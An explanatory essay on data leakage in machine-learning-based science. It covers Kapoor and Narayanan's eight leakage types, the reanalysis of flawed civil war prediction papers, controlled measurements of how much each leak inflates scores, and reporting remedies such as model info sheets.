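# Data leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science

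## What is data leakage, and how does it make a model look better than it is?

Data leakage is an error in how researchers build or test a machine-learning model. It lets the model score well on a test for reasons that will not hold for the cases the researchers care about. Commercial data analysts have known about the problem for decades. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) examined it across the sciences. They focused on what they call ML-based science, meaning research that offers a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Examples include a political scientist's claim that an algorithm can foresee civil wars and a psychiatrist's claim that brain scans reveal suicide risk, both of which rest mostly on test scores.

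### Training, testing and AUC

A model is built from a table in which each row is a case, such as a patient. Most columns hold inputs, called features (age, blood pressure, the activity of a gene), and one column holds the outcome, or label, that the researcher wants to predict. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the features. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical model, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training it means finding the weights that best fit the rows. Newer methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, can fit much more complex patterns.

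Machine-learning algorithms can fit patterns that are not real. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a method that predicts by looking up the most similar row in its training data. It gets every training row right, whether or not it has learned anything useful. Researchers therefore train the algorithm on some rows, the training set, and score it on others, the test set, whose labels they withhold from the model. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation. They split the table into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until they have tested on every part, and average the ten scores.

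A test score estimates how well a model will perform on new cases, such as next year's patients. The estimate is fair if nothing about the test rows has influenced the model, if the model uses only features that would be available when making a real prediction, and if the test rows resemble the population the claim is about, which Kapoor and Narayanan call the distribution of scientific interest.

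The score is often the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two sick patients risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four sick–healthy pairs correctly and one (0.4 against 0.6) wrongly, so its AUC is 0.75. Researchers like the measure because it does not depend on where they set the cut-off between "sick" and "healthy". It is also more informative than accuracy when the outcome is rare. If war breaks out in 1% of cases, a model that always predicts peace is 99% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

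### The definition

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) gives the older account of leakage, defining it as the introduction of information about the outcome that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Later writers usually paraphrase this as information that the model would not have at prediction time. The paper drew on cases from industry and prediction contests, including a 2011 social-network challenge that Narayanan and two co-authors had won by de-anonymising the contest's data. It recommended keeping everything used for learning strictly separate from everything used for predicting.

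Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Because the relationship is absent from the population that the claim is about, it usually inflates the measured performance. This definition is broader than that of Kaufman and colleagues, which requires a piece of information that got in where it should not have. Neither definition has become standard, and *Don't Push the Button!*, a 2024 survey of the subject, notes that the literature still lacks a formal one.

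Leakage differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. A test on properly separated data exposes overfitting because those quirks do not recur in the test set, but leakage makes the test unreliable. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a software guide, warns against confusing leakage with poor performance caused by a hard task or too little data.

### Two constructed examples

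Both of these cases are invented, to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of new cases, but a careless merge of two spreadsheets has left 20% of the test rows in the training set as well, and the model has memorised them. It scores 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. The inflation, meaning the score with leakage minus the score of the same analysis without it, is six points. More generally, if the model is right on a share *a* of new cases and a share *d* of test rows are copies, the inflation is *d*(1 − *a*). The same amount of duplication therefore inflates a poor model's score more than a good one's. With 20% copies, a model that guesses (50%) gains ten points and an excellent one (95%) gains one. The formula assumes the model memorises the copied rows perfectly, which flexible methods come close to doing and logistic regression generally does not.

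In the other example, the training and test sets share no rows. There are 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 features unrelated to the illness, each set by a coin flip for every patient. Each feature has a probability of about 0.0033 of matching the labels in at least 35 of the 50 patients, so about 16 of the 5,000 will do so by chance. A researcher selects those 16 using all 50 patients, then sets ten patients aside as a test set. Each selected feature matches the labels in roughly 71% of the patients, and since the ten are a random draw from the 50, it matches in about seven of them. A majority vote among fifteen of the features would classify around 96% of the test patients correctly on average, but only 50% of new patients. If the researcher had selected features using only the 40 training patients, the features would have matched the test labels about half the time, and the test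 would have shown accuracy of about 50% on average.

Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* demonstrate leakage with made-up data in which the "genes" are random numbers and the "cancer" is a coin flip. The true error rate is about 50%, but choosing the genes on all the data before cross-validating gives an estimate of 3%. Ambroise and McLachlan showed a similar effect on gene data in 2002. According to the textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, they got an error of zero in one case even after scrambling the labels.

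### The eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Four of them involve failing to keep the test data separate from training. The most basic is having *no test set*, so the researcher tests the model on the same data used to train it. This mistake is common. Poldrack and colleagues examined 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patient outcomes, and 45 of them reported only how well the model fitted its training data. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist by 19 researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan, cites this figure.

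*Pre-processing on training and test data together* is easier to miss because the researcher does split the data, but too late. Before training, researchers usually rescale columns, fill in missing values with estimates from the rest of the data (imputation), and sometimes add copies or synthetic variants of a rare outcome (oversampling). If they do this to the whole table, the test rows influence the training rows. The amount of leakage depends on the step. An average taken over all rows leaks very little information. Imputation can leak more, because if it uses the outcome column, a filled-in feature in a test row contains some information about that row's own outcome. Oversampling before the split puts near-copies of the same case in both sets, and Vandewiele and colleagues found this error behind the optimistic results of 21 papers on the risk of pre-term birth. *Not All Data Leakage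 Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) instead classifies leaks by what is leaked (test inputs, test labels or whole rows), and this type, a single category in Kapoor and Narayanan's classification, can involve any of them.

The coin-flip example illustrates *feature selection on training and test data*. Perhaps the best-known case is a study that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. Sasse and colleagues report that it was retracted because the researchers had chosen their features in a way prone to leakage. Selecting features separately in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training rows, prevents this problem. It is slower and can yield a different set of features each time, which Sasse and colleagues suspect is why some practitioners avoid it.

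*Duplicates* can get into a dataset even when whoever trains the model is careful. In medical imaging, "Frankenstein" datasets combine several public collections, and two of those collections may contain images from the same source. A random split can then put copies of the same image in both the training and test sets.

Another familiar leak occurs when a team tries thirty models on the same test set and reports the best. The team has used the test labels to choose a model, even though it never trained on the test rows. Sasse and colleagues count this as leakage because they treat any data researchers use to make decisions as training data. Kapoor and Narayanan do not list it as a separate type, but it breaks their general rule that the test set must also stay separate during modelling and evaluation.

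Perfectly separating the training and test data does not prevent leakage from *illegitimate features*, because these features appear in both sets and the model does well on both. Filho and colleagues found that a prominent study predicting hypertension had included the use of blood-pressure drugs among its features. For a new, undiagnosed patient, that column would be empty, and if the doctor already knows that the patient takes the drugs, the prediction is unnecessary. Epic, an American health-software company, made the same mistake in a sepsis model that it released to hospitals nationwide. One input was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors typically prescribe after they have diagnosed sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this type of leakage into subtypes, because only someone who knows the field can judge whether a feature is legitimate for a given question.

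In the remaining types of leakage, the test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. *Temporal leakage* occurs when a model is meant to forecast but its test set contains data from before the training set. If researchers split twenty years of records at random, for example, the model will be tested on records from 2011 after training on records from 2012. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list on their Princeton project site, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes Tu and colleagues' review of software engineering research under this type, with 11 of 58 papers affected.

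*Dependence between training and test cases* is a weaker form of duplication. Oner and colleagues examined a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, in which images from the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The study made a claim about new patients but tested the model on patients it had already seen. Relatives can have a similar effect. Sasse and colleagues predicted psychological test scores from brain scans in a dataset that contains twins and siblings, and accuracy was higher when they let members of the same family appear in both sets than when they kept each family together. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the overlap does no harm if the claim concerns cases with the same dependence, such as future scans of patients already on file. Otherwise the remedy is to split the data by patient, family or region, but researchers often do not know which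 cases belong together.

The last form of leakage is *sampling bias in the test set*. Bone and colleagues criticised work on diagnosing autism for leaving out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. A model tested without them will look better than it would in a clinic. Geography can have the same effect. Zech and colleagues found that models trained to spot pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did not carry over to another's, because the hospitals produce their images in subtly different ways.

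### Why borrowed remedies fall short

Kapoor and Narayanan think the methods that contest organisers and companies have long used against leakage mostly don't work for scientists. In a prediction contest, an impartial third party assembles the data and keeps the evaluation set from the entrants until the contest ends. A scientist normally has access to the whole dataset while building the model, so every choice of feature or method could let in test information, and nobody else is in a position to stop it. Contests can have leakage too. Kaufman and colleagues' examples show that an organiser can withhold the labels and still leave the answer recoverable from the inputs.

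As another safeguard, companies can release a model on a small scale and watch what happens. This works because the model is a component of a product, and a rough idea of its quality is enough to decide whether to keep it. A scientific claim may depend on a modest gap between two models, which a rough idea of their quality cannot establish, and a researcher who wants to understand the causes of war has no product to release. This difference between companies and researchers matters less where experiments can quickly test a model's predictions. *REFORMS* concedes that when a laboratory can directly verify a model's suggestion, such as the properties of a new drug, verification may be more useful than a checklist.

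### How far the word should stretch

Sampling bias is arguably not leakage, because nothing has leaked. In the autism case, the training and test sets may be separate, every feature legitimate, and the score correct for the people tested. Statisticians already call this problem selection bias and poor external validity, and if "leakage" covers it too, the word may come to mean little more than "the result was too optimistic". The remedies also differ, since limiting the claim to clear-cut cases makes the autism result true, but no rewording can fix the 76% in the duplicates example, which doesn't describe performance on any population of new cases.

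Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but argue that, like the other types, it comes from spurious correlation between features and outcome and leads to an overestimate of performance. They added this defence for the journal version. Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), lists the same eight types without it. Sasse and colleagues make a similar argument about features that are missing at prediction time. They grant that this "could be viewed as learning incorrect information rather than leakage", but include it because it makes a model seem to generalise better than it does.

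The reply is right about effects, but its account of causes fits some cases better than others. A pneumonia model that picks up on one hospital's way of producing images has learned a spurious correlation in the ordinary sense. A model tested only on clear-cut autism may have learned nothing false; the researchers just tested it on easier cases. Leaving out the hard cases arguably makes the features and the diagnosis look more closely linked than they are, but calling that a spurious correlation stretches the meaning of "spurious" as well as "leakage".

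Other writers classify leakage differently. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, still calls mismatches between the test split and real use leakage, but puts them in a separate class because the mechanism is different. *REFORMS* shares two authors with the taxonomy, but its leakage module covers separation, dependence and legitimate features, while sample representativeness is covered under data quality.

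According to Kapoor and Narayanan, a model may have leakage when researchers test it on one population but make a claim about another. If the test and the claim cover the same population, and somebody then applies the result to a similar but distinct one, any failure is a lack of generalisation. For example, a study that tests a model on one hospital's X-rays and reports results for that hospital does not have this kind of leakage, even if the model fails at another hospital. It would have leakage if it used the same test to claim that the model detects pneumonia in general. Whether there is leakage therefore depends on how the claim is worded, and *REFORMS* notes that research articles do not always say clearly which population they mean.

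Counting sampling bias as leakage changes the tally of affected papers less than one might expect. In the Princeton list, sampling bias is the sole error in only one entry, a review of three ecology papers. Every other entry that includes it also includes errors that the narrower definitions cover, though the list does not show how many individual papers in those entries had only sampling bias.

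## What did Kapoor and Narayanan find, and does it amount to a crisis?

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found errors in their own fields, then added up the papers criticised in those reviews, rather than searching hundreds of papers for leakage themselves. Some reviews covered a whole literature, while others were short comments on a single paper. The 2023 article draws on 22 reviews from 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, and six reported more than one type.

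Kapoor and Narayanan could not search for such reviews systematically, because each field has its own names for the same mistakes. They therefore offer their total as a lower bound on the number of affected papers. The total is also likely to be an undercount because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, and would have missed any error not evident from the text.

### Three counts

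Kapoor and Narayanan's total of affected papers has changed twice. It was 329 in their July 2022 preprint, from 20 reviews in 17 fields, and 294 in their 2023 article. The list on their project site, still dated May 2024, has 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields.

The lower bound fell from 329 papers to 294 even though the number of reviews rose, and a comparison of the tables explains why. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of Covid-19 imaging models and all 30 in a review of computer security research, but the project list counts only 16 and 22 of them. Presumably the reviewers had found some fault in every paper but leakage in only some. The project list also includes 1 paper from a neuroimaging review by Ahmed and colleagues and 18 from another by Li and colleagues. Both reviews are among the article's sources but missing from the preprint. These changes account for the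 whole difference (329 − 46 − 8 + 19 = 294). The smaller figure is the better one, but the correction also shows how much the total depends on a few entries, since the Covid-19 and security reviews had supplied 92 of the original 329 papers.

The later increase to 648 papers came from adding more reviews, so it isn't evidence that leakage was spreading. One of those reviews, a study of legal prediction by Medvedeva and colleagues, accounts for 156 of the papers.

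### What the list can support

Twenty of the 41 entries give the number of papers reviewed as well as the number with errors. In 11 of the 20, more than half the papers had errors. The share of papers with errors ranged from 15% in one neuroimaging review (18 of 122) to 100% in two small reviews, one on family relations and the other on satellite imaging.

These entries can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in ML-based science. Together they list 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55% (48% without the legal review), but people tend to audit a field when they already suspect trouble, and a review that found nothing wrong would not be listed. The coverage is also uneven. Of the 17 fields in the 2023 article, 13 belong to medicine, biology or brain research, and the other four are software engineering, IT operations, computer security and satellite imaging.

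The list does support the more modest claim that researchers in fields with little contact keep making the same few mistakes, and that in some of those fields the mistakes affected most of the checked papers. It cannot show whether the papers' conclusions would have held without the errors. To find out, Kapoor and Narayanan redid the analyses in one field.

### The civil war study

Kapoor and Narayanan chose civil war prediction because political scientists had recently begun to report near-perfect results with complex models. They searched for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124. Fifteen of these focused on predicting civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of all 12 and found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.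 All four had appeared in leading journals.

The most influential was *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War*, by Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues. They reported in 2016 that a random forest predicted the outbreak of war far better than the logistic regressions then in use. Their test set covered the years after 2000, but more than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no value in any row.

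Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values by running imputation software on the training and test rows together, with the outcome column included. In most test rows, the outcome was one of the few values that were not missing. The software therefore filled in economic figures that matched each country's outcome, such as figures that went with war in the training data for a country where war had broken out. The random forest was then tested on figures derived from the outcome it was supposed to predict.

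This leak helped the random forest more than it helped logistic regression. One important feature was the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the imputed values didn't overlap at all, and those for peace fell in a narrow band. A random forest can learn that values inside a band mean peace. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so its predicted probability of war can only rise steadily or fall steadily as the value increases.

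Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data. They generated 2,000 cases, half war and half peace, with one feature whose average differed between the two groups by one standard deviation. No method can classify more than about 69% of such cases correctly. They then deleted up to 95% of the feature's values, filled the gaps as Muchlinski and colleagues had, and tested a random forest. The more data they deleted, the more accurate the forest appeared.

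Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released with the missing values already imputed, and split it into training and test rows afterwards. Less of this dataset had been missing, about 17%, but the imputed values still carried information about the outcome. Three of the four failures therefore come from one source. This shows that one leak can affect several papers, but also that the four failures are not independent evidence of how often political scientists make such errors.

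Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) used a different dataset and made a different mistake, in a paper mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions. Several of their features effectively recorded the outcome, such as whether a war had ended and how many wars other researchers counted as in progress. They also compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. A rule that repeats the previous year's outcome is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the models beat it once Kapoor and Narayanan had removed the leaking features.

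The table gives the scores of the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each paper. These are AUCs, except those from Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, who reported accuracy.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
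| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, the complex model's lead in Wang's paper shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01. The corrected scores still come from cross-validation, which mixes earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the same models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, logistic regression scored 0.80 and the complex model 0.77, even though political scientists had designed the regressions to explain past wars, not to predict new ones.

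The corrected scores for Muchlinski and colleagues need more caution. Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the test set again using only the training rows, which removes the leak but leaves a test set made almost entirely of estimates. They say they do not endorse testing on such data. The AUC of 0.64 on this test set shows that the original evidence was worthless, but it does not show how well a random forest would do with observed data. The corrections to Colaresi and Mahmood and to Wang, where most of the values were observed, are better evidence that complex models have no large advantage.

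### An earlier dispute over the same paper

Other researchers had already criticised the 2016 paper without finding this leak. Gill (2018) reports in *Adventures in Replication* that the journal *Political Analysis* had rerun the analysis in-house and missed the errors. In 2017 the journal received two independent critiques. One was by Wang, whose paper is among the four above. The other was by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), who argued in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It* that the 2016 team had used a single round of cross-validation both to tune the random forest and to estimate its error, and that the 2016 paper's conclusions did not hold once they applied the method correctly.

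The original team replied in the same journal with *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2018). They admitted that two of their figures were wrong, that they had posted the wrong code and data for the test on later years, and that they had since lost part of the originals. After rebuilding the analysis and getting similar results, they stood by their findings. They wrote that exact replication matters but "should not be fetishized", because a fraudulent paper can replicate perfectly and a sound one can fail to.

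They also cited Wang's replication and the paper by Colaresi and Mahmood as confirmation of their claim. Both had used the dataset with the leaked values, so neither was an independent check. After the 2018 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan found the imputation error in the rebuilt code too, so the reply does not address that finding. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for responding to drafts of their article, which does not mean that the three agreed with it.

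### Missing margins of error

Another weakness, separate from leakage, was that nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty. This matters a great deal when the outcome is rare. Kapoor and Narayanan found no leakage in the work of Blair and Sambanis (2020), who reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate and said it outperformed the alternatives. The test set had more than 15,000 rows but only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan resampled it and got a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95, a range from mediocre to excellent. The four rival models had almost the same interval, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

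The same caution applies to the corrected scores. Muchlinski and colleagues' test set contains 19 outbreaks of war and Colaresi and Mahmood's contains 29, so a gap of 0.04 in either direction means little. The evidence supports Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion that complex models are not substantively better, but it doesn't show that logistic regression is superior or that complex models could never help.

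### Is "reproducibility" the right word?

Kapoor and Narayanan say that the four papers "fail to reproduce", although two of them are computationally reproducible, meaning that the original code and data give the published results. Kapoor and Narayanan got the published AUC of 0.94 when they ran Wang's code, and the published 0.91 when they ran Colaresi and Mahmood's.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider that standard too low, because a paper with a bug in its code would pass. They call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. They decide what counts as an error by what machine-learning researchers generally agree on, such as the rule that test data must not be used in training.

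Many researchers define reproducibility more narrowly. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, define it as getting a study's results again from the same data and procedure, and use "replicability" for getting consistent results in different studies. The narrow definition is more practical because it separates two problems with different remedies. A journal can require authors to share their code, but sharing leaky code does not fix it. In the broad sense, "irreproducible" could mean that the code is missing, that it is wrong, or both, so "invalid" would have been a clearer description of the four civil war papers.

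The term "reproducibility crisis" can mislead people about the findings because it calls to mind psychology, where researchers repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same result. Most of the 294 papers are on the list because a reviewer found a flaw in the method, and nobody has tested their claims on new data. Kapoor and Narayanan explain on their project site that a failure in their sense shows only that the evidence for a claim falls short or that the claim holds more narrowly than its authors said, not that the claim is wrong. They also don't treat such failures as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan reports several in his own work.

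### Is it a crisis?

Kapoor and Narayanan call this a crisis for two reasons. They consider the failures systemic, because nearly every field that has looked for them systematically has found them, often in most of the papers reviewed. They also say no systemic remedy is in place, so each field rediscovers the same errors.

"Systemic" is a fair description of leakage in the fields where researchers have looked for it. But "crisis" also suggests that leakage affects a large share of all machine-learning-based science, and only random samples could establish that. Destefanis and colleagues took one in a single field, the prediction of which parts of a program contain bugs. They drew 101 papers at random from those published between 2019 and 2023, and two people read each one. Twenty-four papers had no separate test of any kind, which is the most basic error in Kapoor and Narayanan's classification,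 and the readers could not tell whether another seven had one. The 24 are about a quarter of the 97 papers to which the question applied. With a sample of this size, the true share in the field could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

That probably underestimates leakage as a whole, because the audit did not check for subtler types such as duplicates or illegitimate features. Those would often be impossible to find anyway, since only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code. Counting all the problems they looked for, including weak statistics and poor reporting, Destefanis and colleagues found no improvement over the five years. But the period ends in the year Kapoor and Narayanan's article appeared, so the audit cannot show whether the warning had any effect.

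In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) examined 19 later studies, all dated 2024 or after in the bibliography. They rated 14 as having high leakage, mostly because the models used blood or urine measurements that doctors also use to define the disease. Those 14 reported an average accuracy of 95.5%, against 80.2% for the other five.

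The 15-point gap does not measure how much leakage inflated accuracy, because the two groups of studies used different patients and data. When Hossain and colleagues added leaking features to models trained on the same data, accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 points. However, the models without those features already scored above 92%, so they had little room to improve.

They devised the scoring scheme themselves, and some of the resulting judgments are debatable. In a few of the 14 studies, the researchers took the measurements before the outcome occurred. A doctor trying to predict kidney disease would have today's blood test, so using it may be legitimate. The case against the eight studies that used one public dataset of 400 patients is much stronger, because the tests and the diagnosis in that dataset come from the same point in time. A model trained on it can largely reconstruct the diagnosis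 from the measurements that define it. All eight studies came out after Kapoor and Narayanan's article.

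## How much does leakage change results, and what prevents it?

Researchers can directly measure how much each kind of leakage matters by running the same analysis twice on the same data, once correctly and once with a single deliberate leak. A count of affected papers does not show this, because an error that adds 0.001 to an AUC counts the same as one that makes a worthless model look excellent. Two researchers, each working alone, ran such comparisons on a range of datasets in 2026.

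### Two controlled measurements

Roth used 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median number of rows was about 1,900, and the median number of features was 18. Each comparison ran a leaky and a clean version of the same analysis on the same five cross-validation folds, mostly with logistic regression and random forests. To see how much scores vary by chance, Roth also compared clean analyses that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The AUC of a random forest typically varied by about 0.003, so effects smaller than that may be noise.

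Sharma used only eight datasets, two of them synthetic, but tested three kinds of model on each. With five leaks and five random splits of each dataset, there were 600 paired comparisons. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. To test leaks from target encoding and feature selection, Sharma added meaningless columns, so that any gain from them had to come from the leak.

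The table gives the average inflation in AUC.

| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling fitted on all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Median imputation fitted on all the data | not tested | −0.001 |
| Feature selection on all the data | 0.001 with few features, 0.018 with many | 0.019 |
| Target encoding on all the data | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Copies of test rows in the training set | 0.013 to 0.026 (10% copied) | 0.015 (20% copied) |
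| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | 0.040 | not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.016 to 0.045 | not tested |
| Random split of data that change over time | 0.023 | not tested |

Textbooks warn most about pre-processing on all the data, the kind of leak that changed results least. In eight of the nine tests of it that Roth reported, AUC changed by 0.001 or less. In the ninth, which chained three such steps, the leaky analysis scored 0.007 lower than the correct one.

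Leaks that involve the outcome, or whole rows, inflated results more. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its rows, so a row's own outcome is part of that average and counts for more when the category is small. When Sharma varied the size of the categories, the inflation for logistic regression was 0.059 with about two rows per category and 0.006 with fifty.

Duplicates inflated scores more for models that memorise rows more readily. In Roth's tests, the inflation was smallest for naive Bayes (a very simple method) and logistic regression, larger for random forests, and largest for single decision trees. Sharma likewise found that duplicates inflated scores by 0.026 for random forests and 0.007 for logistic regression. Leakage from feature selection showed the opposite pattern, inflating scores by about 0.025 for logistic regression and only 0.007 for random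 forests, perhaps because a forest can ignore useless columns by itself. So leakage doesn't always favour the more complex model, although it did in the civil war papers.

### How far to trust the numbers

Roth's largest figures are the least certain. The 0.040 gap for choosing among ten models compares the winner with a model picked at random, and the winner is often a better model, not just one that scored higher on the test. On datasets with 100,000 rows, where luck hardly matters, a gap of 0.035 remained, which Roth attributes to real differences between the models. Roth nevertheless estimates that about 90% of the gap at ordinary sample sizes is spurious. By the same method, real differences would account for about 0.006 with 2,000 rows and 0.030 with 5,000. That jump is hard to believe and may have occurred because the larger sample sizes used a different set of datasets.

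The baseline also has a problem. When the "leaky" analysis had only one model to choose from, the difference should have been zero because there was nothing to select, but it was −0.021. Roth attributes this to noise. An average over 2,047 datasets would not be that far from zero by chance, so the two analyses probably measured performance in slightly different ways.

The 0.045 for random seeds comes from one experiment. In another, the best of ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with any seed. The paper doesn't explain why the two results differ. Selecting on the test set clearly inflates scores on datasets of ordinary size, but the evidence supports a range of one to a few hundredths better than any exact value.

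The temporal figure is based on 14 datasets with real dates. Roth compared a random split with one that always tests on later rows, using training sets of equal size. The random split scored higher in only 8 of the 14. The biggest gap, 0.12, came from a 20,000-row sample of credit card fraud data, and it shrank to 0.013 on the full 284,000 rows. As a control, Roth ran the same comparison on 92 sets of currency prices, where past patterns should not help, and found a difference of −0.006. Temporal leakage therefore seems to matter when conditions change during the period the data covers, but 14 datasets are too few to show how much it matters in general.

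Sharma's averages are imprecise, with a 95% interval for target encoding of 0.006 to 0.049. The averages may also be too low for difficult problems, because a clean analysis already scored above 0.95 on five of the eight datasets, which left little room for inflation. On survey data about extramarital affairs, where the clean AUC was 0.70, target encoding added 0.098.

Both studies use tables with binary outcomes and mostly independent rows. Roth tested dependence between rows on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, and found an effect of 0.01. Neither study tested illegitimate features, such as the antibiotics in the sepsis model, and these can almost fully reveal the outcome. No one has yet independently replicated either study. Sharma has released the paired results, but Roth's raw result files are not yet public.

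A difference in score of a few hundredths can decide a scientific claim. For example, the random forest of Muchlinski and colleagues beat the best logistic regression by 0.04 in the published figures. The usual margins of error are too narrow to offer much protection. Roth found that the standard 95% interval from cross-validation contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time. The folds share most of their training data, so their scores vary less than scores from independent tests would.

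### Why imputation was decisive in the civil war papers

The term "imputation" covers two very different procedures. The one in Sharma's study had no measurable effect, but the other accounts for three of the four failures that Kapoor and Narayanan found in civil war prediction.

Sharma deleted 20% of the values at random and filled each gap with the column's median. Every gap in a column gets the same value regardless of the row's outcome, so the filled-in value cannot help a model tell the outcomes apart. Including the test rows when calculating the median only shifts it slightly.

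Muchlinski and colleagues, by contrast, let their imputation software use the outcome column, including in the test rows. In effect, this was closer to target encoding than to filling in a median, but it put information about the outcome into far more columns.

The share of missing values also matters, but it cannot be the main explanation. Colaresi and Mahmood's paper and Wang's paper reused a dataset with a slightly smaller share of missing values than Sharma's experiment, although one important column was missing about half its values. Correcting the imputation still lowered the AUC of the best complex model in each paper by more than 0.1.

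Gaps in real data are also seldom random. A government at war may stop publishing economic statistics, so a missing value is itself evidence about the outcome. Roth lists such gaps as outside the scope of the study, and none of its listed experiments tests imputation. The reassuring results therefore apply only to simple pre-processing that ignores the outcome. A researcher who uses them to justify imputing before splitting the data could repeat the civil war error.

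### Small samples

Leakage does more harm when data are scarce. Roth drew samples of different sizes from the same 239 datasets and repeated four of the leaks. Choosing a model on the test set added 0.115 with 50 rows and 0.053 with 2,000. The effect of oversampling before the split, the error in the 21 papers on pre-term birth, fell from 0.247 to 0.069 on the datasets where one outcome was rare enough to need oversampling. Scaling added no more than 0.005 at any size.

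Roth also ran a regression across all the datasets and concluded that size explains almost nothing, so no dataset is large enough to be safe. The sampling experiment is better evidence because it compares each dataset with a smaller version of itself, whereas the regression compares datasets that differ in many other ways. The advice to prevent leakage at every size is still sound, since duplicates and illegitimate features remain as the data grow.

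Roth reports that an earlier study by Rosenblatt and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, measured five forms of leakage on shared brain-imaging datasets and found that small datasets made leakage worse. Some of the leaks were specific to brain imaging, such as those from corrections for differences between scanning sites.

The number of features relative to the number of rows matters for the same reason. Roth found that selecting features on all the data added 0.001 on datasets with few features relative to rows. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows. Genetics and brain imaging datasets often have far more features than patients, as in the coin-flip example, so an average from ordinary tabular datasets is a poor guide for those fields.

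### Model info sheets and REFORMS

The basic remedy is to split the data first and fit every later step on the training rows alone. When researchers must also choose among models, nested cross-validation keeps the test rows out of that choice. An inner round picks the model using only the training data, and an outer round scores it on the test rows. Leaks persist even though these methods are old, so Kapoor and Narayanan turned to improving how studies are reported.

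Their model info sheet is a form of 21 questions that researchers fill in and publish with a paper. The answers have to add up to three arguments:

- The test data had no influence on the training data at any stage of pre-processing, modelling or evaluation.
- Every feature is legitimate for the claim. One justification may cover a whole group of features, such as a person's location history, but no feature may go without one.
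- The test set comes from the population that the claim is about.

Nine of the form's questions concern the separation of training and test data, including duplicates and related cases. Others ask how the rows were selected and whether the test data come later in time. Kapoor and Narayanan place the burden of proof on the researcher. They note that most papers contain none of the three arguments, though some partly address the first by reporting a score on separate data. The form is also a compromise for journals, because reviewers often receive no code and seldom have time to check the code they do receive for errors.

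Kapoor and Narayanan applied the form to the four flawed civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak they had found. This is weak evidence because they already knew the errors and had designed the questions around the kinds of error in their survey. The exercise shows that the form asks about the relevant errors. It doesn't show whether the original researchers would have answered the questions accurately, or whether a reviewer would have noticed that an answer such as "we imputed all the rows together" describes a mistake.

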